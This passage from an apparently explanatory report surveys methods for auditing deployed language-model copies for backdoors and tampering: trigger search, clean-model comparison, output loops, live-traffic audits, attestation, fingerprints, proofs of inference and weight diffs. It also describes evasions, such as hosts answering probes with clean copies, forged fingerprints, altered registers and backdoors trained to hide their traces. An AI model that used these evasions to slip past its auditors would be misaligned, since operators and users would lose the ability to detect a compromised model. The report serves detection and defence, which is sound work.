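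The prompt also has to request a task in which the hidden behaviour can appear. A backdoor that inserts flaws into code will stay hidden unless the auditor asks for code. Combining each group of phrases with ten different tasks would bring the total to 5,000 prompts per copy. If the trigger worked only half the time among other phrases, the auditor could test each group five times, with the phrases in a new order each time. This would detect the trigger about 97% of the time if the attempts were independent, but it would take five times as many prompts.

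Some triggers defeat the method or make it much more expensive:

| What sets off the backdoor | Prompts per copy, with up to 100 phrases each |
|---|---|
| One phrase, anywhere in the prompt | 500, plus about 7 to isolate it |
| One phrase, only at the start of the prompt | 50,000 |
| Two phrases together, anywhere in the prompt | At least about 250,000 |
| Three phrases together, anywhere in the prompt | At least about 129 million |

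Pooling doesn't help find a trigger phrase that works only at the start of a prompt, because each prompt has only one start. If the trigger requires two phrases together, the auditor has to cover about 1.25 billion pairs. A prompt with 100 phrases covers 4,950 pairs, so the auditor needs at least about 250,000 prompts. A simple design divides the list into 1,000 groups of 50 and gives each pair of groups its own prompt, which takes 499,500 prompts per copy. That is far fewer than 1.25 billion separate tests, but testing the whole fleet would still take about 500 million prompts.

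*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a 2024 attack that places several trigger phrases in different parts of the prompt, such as the instruction and the text it applies to. The backdoor works only if all the phrases appear. On one dataset, poisoning about 3% of the training data was enough for the attack to succeed every time.

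The trigger may also be missing from the list. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) used triggers made of three random words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such sequences, so a list of 50,000 phrases would almost certainly miss the right one. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) notes that a trigger can also be a sentence structure or a writing style, which no list of phrases covers. Context can matter too, as with the caching bug in Anthropic's coding tool, which no phrase could set off.

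### Comparing a suspect with a pool of clean models

Auditors can also look for a backdoor's traces without guessing the trigger. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical consumer protection authority that poses as an ordinary customer and orders an image classifier from a training service. The authority supplies the data and the training recipe, then checks whether the service added a backdoor. The backdoors are semantic, meaning the trigger is a natural kind of image instead of a fixed pattern. In one example, the classifier labels pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses.

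The method has four steps:

1. The authority trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored classifiers on its own machines.
2. It runs the suspect and each clean classifier on the same images and measures how far apart their class scores are.
3. It takes the suspect's median distance from the clean classifiers.
4. It flags the suspect if this distance exceeds the threshold that best separates its own clean and backdoored classifiers.

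Berta and colleagues measured success by Youden's J, which is power minus the false-alarm rate, so 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With ordinary test images, J was between 0.86 and 1.00 on the main sets of classifiers. A J of 0.86 means the method judged 26 of 28 classifiers correctly. The method could work without the trigger because these backdoors were not silent, and the classifiers often assigned other unusual images to the attacker's chosen class.

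A service that knows the method can suppress such traces. Berta and colleagues trained some backdoored classifiers to imitate a clean one on ordinary images, and included 15 of them in a varied set of 50. J fell to between 0.39 and 0.48 with ordinary test images, but was 0.68 to 0.72 with generated images that the suspect confidently assigned to a class even though they differed from normal members of that class. The closer a backdoor comes to case C, the more the auditor needs inputs that resemble the trigger.

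The study does not fully match output-only access, because its best distance measure uses the classifier's raw scores and its image generator needs the classifier's weights. Preparing the pool takes about 100 times as much computation as training one model, though the authority can reuse it while the task stays secret. A fleet auditor could use the other copies as the pool instead of training one. Unaltered copies of one model should differ much less than separately trained models do. But 14 clean models are too few to show that a test's false-alarm rate is low enough for a fleet. Even if the test flags none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 19%.

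### Feeding a model its own output

Hasan and Hossain tested a method that needs only the text a language model returns. The auditor sends an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", then sends each reply back as the next prompt for up to ten steps, starting a new conversation each time. They expected the text to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data and eventually reach a trigger.

They fine-tuned six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on 2,000 examples each. In 1,600 of these, the reply to a malicious request, such as "show my login credentials", was the name of a type of attack. They then tried 20 starting prompts on each model and compared the loops with sending the same prompt ten times. The table shows how many of the 20 produced an alarm.

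| Model | Backdoored, loop | Backdoored, same prompt repeated | Clean, loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 120 | 23 | 1 | 2 |

The loops exposed five of the six models, and 92% of the alarms were correct. The result for Llama-3.2 is weak because the clean version produced more alarms than the backdoored one. In one of these false alarms, the clean model only mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition. Stopping after four steps exposed the same five models, with no false alarms and 60% fewer queries.

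These backdoors were noticeable even without a trigger. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and the triggers were plainly malicious requests rather than secret phrases. The fine-tuned models also gave shorter, more informal replies, often in lower case. When asked "Can you help me?", the clean Granite model offered help in two full sentences, while the backdoored one replied "of course! what do you need?" A fleet auditor could notice that difference by comparing copies on a single prompt, without any loop.

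In case C, the loop loses its advantage. Until the trigger appears, the altered copy writes text with the same distribution as an unaltered copy, so it is no more likely to write the trigger. The chance of success then depends on how often the original model would write the trigger.

Other output-based methods have the same limit in case C. Hasan and Hossain describe ICLScan, a 2025 method that puts examples of a new trigger into the prompt and checks how readily the model learns to respond to it. Models that already have a backdoor learn this more readily than clean ones. ICLScan reached near-perfect accuracy with 10 to 20 queries, but the auditor has to know what type of behaviour the backdoor produces. *ToxScreen* (2026) notes that some altered models will report that they were modified if the auditor asks in the right way.

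## Attestation and audits of live traffic

Output tests work only if the copy answering the auditor's probes is also the copy serving users. If a host answers probes with an unaltered copy and users with an altered one, no output test will detect the alteration. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) found that a dishonest host can recognise unusually sensitive probes more easily than ordinary inputs, which can cancel the probes' advantage.

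An auditor can use probes that look like ordinary requests, as Zhu and colleagues do in the Rank-based Uniformity Test, but such probes usually reveal less about small alterations. The auditor can instead check a random sample of the replies that users have already received.

### Checking real requests after the fact

An audit of live traffic has three steps:

1. A machine that the copies don't control, such as the gateway that distributes requests, records each request and reply, the copy that answered, and the sampling settings and random seed.
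2. After the copies have answered, the auditor picks some of the requests at random.
3. The auditor runs each chosen request and its reply through the reference and measures how well they fit, for example with Token-DiFR.

A copy can't treat the audited requests differently, because they are chosen only after it has answered. This works for an operator that controls the gateway. An outside auditor can't rely on the host's records, since the host could replace bad replies before handing the records over. Customers could instead save their own requests and replies and give the auditor a random sample.

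Suppose an altered copy misbehaves on 1% of its requests and the auditor recognises every bad reply. A random sample of 299 replies from that copy then has a 95% chance of including a bad one, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05.

Covering a fleet of 1,000 copies requires checking 299,000 replies. Sampling from the fleet's combined traffic takes about the same number. The shared address that made probing so difficult is not an obstacle, because the records show which copy gave each reply. But even if the check wrongly flags only one good reply in 100,000, the auditor should expect about three false alarms.

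The 299 replies from each copy also help with case A, the light fine-tune. At 500 tokens per reply, they contain about 150,000 tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues consider 5,000 to 10,000 enough for most checks with Token-DiFR. But a result from that many tokens describes the whole batch, so it may not show which reply was bad.

In case C, an auditor who checks live traffic doesn't have to guess the trigger, as one sending probes would, because an attacker who uses the backdoor has to send it. If the attacker uses it only once in a million requests, a small sample will almost certainly miss it, but an operator could check every reply. Karvonen and colleagues note that a model often processes finished text three to five times as fast as it writes new text. Checking every reply would therefore take roughly a fifth to a third of the machine time spent writing them. The audit would still find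 the backdoor only after someone had used it, and the operator would have to store users' private conversations.

### File hashes and secure hardware

Attestation is evidence, other than ordinary outputs, of which model and software a machine is running. The simplest kind is a hash of the weights file. The operator registers the hash of the approved file, and each machine hashes its own file for comparison.

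Hashing a model with 8 billion parameters, along with training records twice as large as the weights, took only about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 processor in *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025). All 1,000 machines could hash their copies at the same time, without running any prompts.

A matching hash shows that the approved file exists on the machine, but not that the copy loaded it. An intruder who controls the machine can also make it report the registered hash without calculating anything, so the auditor has to trust the machine under suspicion. A receipt that the host signs for each reply has the same problem. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the signature comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

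Secure hardware, known as a trusted execution environment, moves that trust to the chip's manufacturer. The chip contains a secret key that the machine's owner can't read. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash, called a measurement, of the software it loads. The auditor sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurement. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurement with the registered one. The random number prevents the host from reusing an old signature.

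Attestation also covers the program around the model. If an intruder leaves the weights untouched but adds a separate program to look for a trigger, the measured software changes. Attestation can catch altered weights only if the measured software checks the weight file when loading it.

According to Song, anyone relying on this evidence has to trust the manufacturer's keys, the chip's built-in software and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. The method also works only on certain GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so some fleets would have copies with no hardware evidence.

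A host could attest one machine and answer users from another. To prevent this, the measured software can create a new key inside the secure environment and sign every reply with it. A valid signature then links the reply to the machine the auditor checked.

### Fingerprints of internal values

An auditor can learn much more from a model's activations, the internal values it computes for each token, than from the token it picks. In activation fingerprinting, a deployed copy saves a compressed record of some activations with each reply. An auditor who has the weights runs the same text through the reference model and compares the two records.

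*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a method that records the values and positions of the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, less than a thousandth of the space the full activations would take. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

Karvonen and colleagues, however, report that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantization. The TOPLOC record itself appears to contain enough information to detect them, because classifiers they fitted separately to each model detected 4-bit quantization from a few tokens of TOPLOC data.

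Their own method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations differently. The copy and the auditor use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P. If a is the copy's list of activations at some token and â is the reference's, the copy sends f = Pa, the auditor calculates f̂ = Pâ, and the score is the distance

‖f − f̂‖

A random projection might shrink a list of 4,096 numbers to eight. It approximately preserves the distances between lists, so lists that were far apart usually stay far apart.

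Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, compared with 300 for Token-DiFR. When two copies pick the same token, Token-DiFR provides almost no information about whether the copies differ, but their activations can still be different. Harmless variation between machines still makes small changes to the model harder to detect. The table shows how many bytes per token the copy had to send to reach an AUC of 0.999 when the only change was storing the model's record of earlier tokens in 8-bit form.

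| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same type of GPU | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same type of GPU | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different types of GPU | 7.25 | 32 |

Activation fingerprints have a serious weakness when the host is a saboteur. They show that the approved model produces these activations when it reads the reply, but not that it wrote the reply. A host could have an altered copy write the reply, then run the approved model over it to create a perfect fingerprint. A host trying to save money would gain nothing from this, because it would still have to run the approved model, but a saboteur might accept the expense. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining the fingerprint with Token-DiFR, which checks the choice of each token.

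### Proofs that don't require the weights

A customer who doesn't have the weights can't use activation fingerprints, but can use a cryptographic proof of inference. The host first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then send a reply with a proof that the committed model produced that reply. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof, trusting only the cryptography and the checking software. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it also reveals nothing about the weights.

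Such proofs used to be far too slow for large models. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that making one took at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which produces zero-knowledge proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what a fast conventional server needs to process the same text.

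*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Across the models and lengths tested, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. At 6.4 cents per request, proving all 299,000 requests in the live audit would cost about $19,000 if each had 4,096 tokens. Repeating the calculations without proofs would cost about $380 to $470, so an operator who has the weights has little reason to buy proofs.

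The two systems also differ in what they prove. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely one after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling. Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling and the rule for when to stop. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so it suits open-weight models. Auditors must also be able to handle a 135 MiB proof that takes 19 seconds to check.

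Both systems require exact arithmetic, so they prove results for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the usual 16-bit version's most likely token at only 86.3% of positions. An unaltered copy running the usual version would therefore often fail to match the proof. To avoid this, the operator has to serve the whole-number version and accept some loss of accuracy. The loss was small for two other models, whose whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the usual versions on two standard benchmarks.

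Song's system, FlashProve-Next, lets the host keep its ordinary software by allowing for rounding and checking only random samples of the computation. With the default settings, a host could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. The system may still catch a host that secretly uses a smaller model. But a backdoor that inserts one flawed line into a long program changes far fewer tokens, and Song excludes such small changes from the guarantee. Reducing the share that a host can skip or replace from half to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

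*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives up more coverage for speed. On Llama-2-7B, the host commits to all activations in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM, an earlier system for complete proofs, takes 388 seconds. The proof reveals the activations and weights along a path through the network, so a single check leaves most of the calculation unexamined.

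Song notes that a valid proof of inference shows the host has a correct record of the computation, regardless of which GPU did the work. An operator who required a full proof for every reply could therefore block bad replies without knowing which copy was altered. To find the copy, the operator would look for the machine whose replies repeatedly fail verification.

### Finding the first step where two providers disagree

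Refereed delegation is less expensive than a full proof, but it needs at least two providers to do the same job. Arun and colleagues developed Verde, a version for machine learning. It guarantees the right result if just one of the providers is honest, even if the customer doesn't know which one. The customer, or another referee with little computing power, settles any dispute in the following way:

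1. Each provider runs the same job and returns its result. If all the results match, the customer accepts them.
2. If two providers disagree, each sends the referee hashes of its intermediate states. The referee looks for the first state at which the hashes differ.
3. If many steps lie between that state and the one before, the providers rerun this stretch and send hashes at shorter intervals. They repeat this until they have isolated a single training step or one run of the model.
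4. The providers then send hashes for every operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, covering its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation at which these differ.
5. If the providers disagree about which operation to run or where its inputs came from, the referee checks the model's specification and the earlier hashes. If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee recomputes that one operation.

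The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model. With 20 saved states at each level, the providers repeat less than 6% of a training job to settle a dispute. But if all the providers are dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong result, and if they all give the same wrong result, no dispute arises.

Honest providers must also get exactly the same numbers, or harmless rounding differences would start disputes. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that performs additions in the same order on different GPUs. With it, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 58% longer to run on one GPU and 218% longer on another, but the total computation stayed below ten times that of running the model once. The library supported only jobs that fit on a single GPU.

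Verde can search a computation quickly because the steps form a chain. The two providers start from the same state and end in different ones, so there has to be a first step at which they part. If their states match halfway through, the dispute must have arisen in the second half. Binary splitting would therefore narrow a million steps down to one in about 20 comparisons. (Verde sends up to about 100 hashes at a time instead, because they are so short.)

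Each copy in a fleet answers independently, so an auditor who sees copies 1 and 500 give the same answer learns nothing about copies 2 to 499 and still has to run nearly every copy. Verde becomes useful once two copies have disagreed on the same request, because it shows which one departed from the approved model, even without a trusted reference.

A referee also needs a disagreement to settle, and in case C only an input with the trigger produces one. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies a related problem in which a learner has to pick the more accurate of two models with help from two competing experts, one of them honest. Even when the models differ on very few inputs, the learner can choose almost optimally after checking the correct answer to one input. But the experts still have to find the inputs where the models differ, and without prior knowledge of the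 models they may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the input.

The methods differ in who can check the evidence and what that person has to trust:

| Evidence | What it establishes | Who can check it | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weight file | The machine reports the approved file | Anyone with the registered hash | The machine and its software |
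| Signed hardware measurement | The machine started with the approved software | Anyone with the manufacturer's public key | The manufacturer and the security of the chip |
| Activation fingerprint | The approved model has these activations on this text | Someone with the weights and the full text | Their own reference |
| Refereed delegation | The result follows from the agreed model and inputs | A referee with limited computing power | At least one of the providers |
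| Full zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced the proved tokens | Anyone with the commitment | The cryptography and the checking software |

### When the approved weights or the prompt are the problem

All of these checks compare a copy with something the operator registered earlier. If the weights already contained a backdoor when the operator registered them, all 1,000 copies will have the right hash, the hardware will sign the right measurement, and a zero-knowledge proof will correctly show that the committed model wrote the harmful reply.

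Verde can check training as well as running a model, so if one provider secretly adds a backdoor during training, its result will differ from an honest provider's. But if the agreed training data contains poisoned examples, honest providers will all produce the same backdoored model and no dispute will arise. The operator would then have to inspect the data or the model, and some backdoors are provably infeasible to find by testing.

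A changed system prompt is easier to deal with because the operator can register a hash of everything that shapes a reply, including the system prompt, the template and the sampling settings. A hash of the weights alone would still match, since the weights are correct. A hardware measurement would also match if the service loads the prompt after startup and the measurement doesn't include it.

Other methods can check the prompt directly. With TOPLOC, an auditor runs the copy's reply through the reference with the approved system prompt. If the copy used a different prompt, its activations will differ from the reference's. Solberg's proofs specify the exact prompt, so only someone allowed to see the prompt can check them. In Song's system, the commitment includes the hidden system prompt, so a customer can check, without reading the prompt, that the host used the committed one.

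Anyone who can change the register can defeat all of these checks. If the person who altered Grok's instructions had also registered the new prompt as approved, every copy would have passed. An operator can make this harder by requiring a second person to approve each entry and by keeping old entries, so an auditor can see when the prompt changed.

### Reading the weights of a suspect copy

Once the search has singled out one copy, the operator can take its machine out of service and compare its weights with the approved ones. If the weights match, the alteration must be in the prompt, the software or the hardware. If they don't, the differences may reveal what the attacker was trying to do.

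*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* presents a way to look for a trigger without running the suspect model:

1. The auditor subtracts the approved weights from the suspect's.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, the auditor calculates how strongly the differences in the early layers act on that token.
3. The auditor does the same for about five harmless fine-tunes of the approved model and expresses the suspect's scores as standard deviations from their average.
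4. The token with the highest score, leaving out punctuation and short fragments, is the best candidate for part of the trigger.

The third step is essential because any fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens. Without this step, the rankings from two unrelated harmless fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The full method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens for the backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:". For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested across two small models, the top candidate was part of the real trigger.

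These results come from an artificial task and models with well under a billion parameters, so they may not carry over to the models that companies deploy. An attacker who knows the method can also train the backdoor to avoid detection without weakening it. Restoring all the examined weights to their approved values left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the operator should replace the whole copy instead of repairing it.

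Knowing even part of a trigger greatly reduces the remaining work. The auditor can run the suspect and the reference on a machine that no user can reach, and try likely phrases containing the token until the hidden behaviour appears. If the backdoor responds reliably to the full trigger, the auditor can then check each of the other 999 copies for it with a single prompt. The operator can also search the stored requests for the trigger to find out who used it and when.
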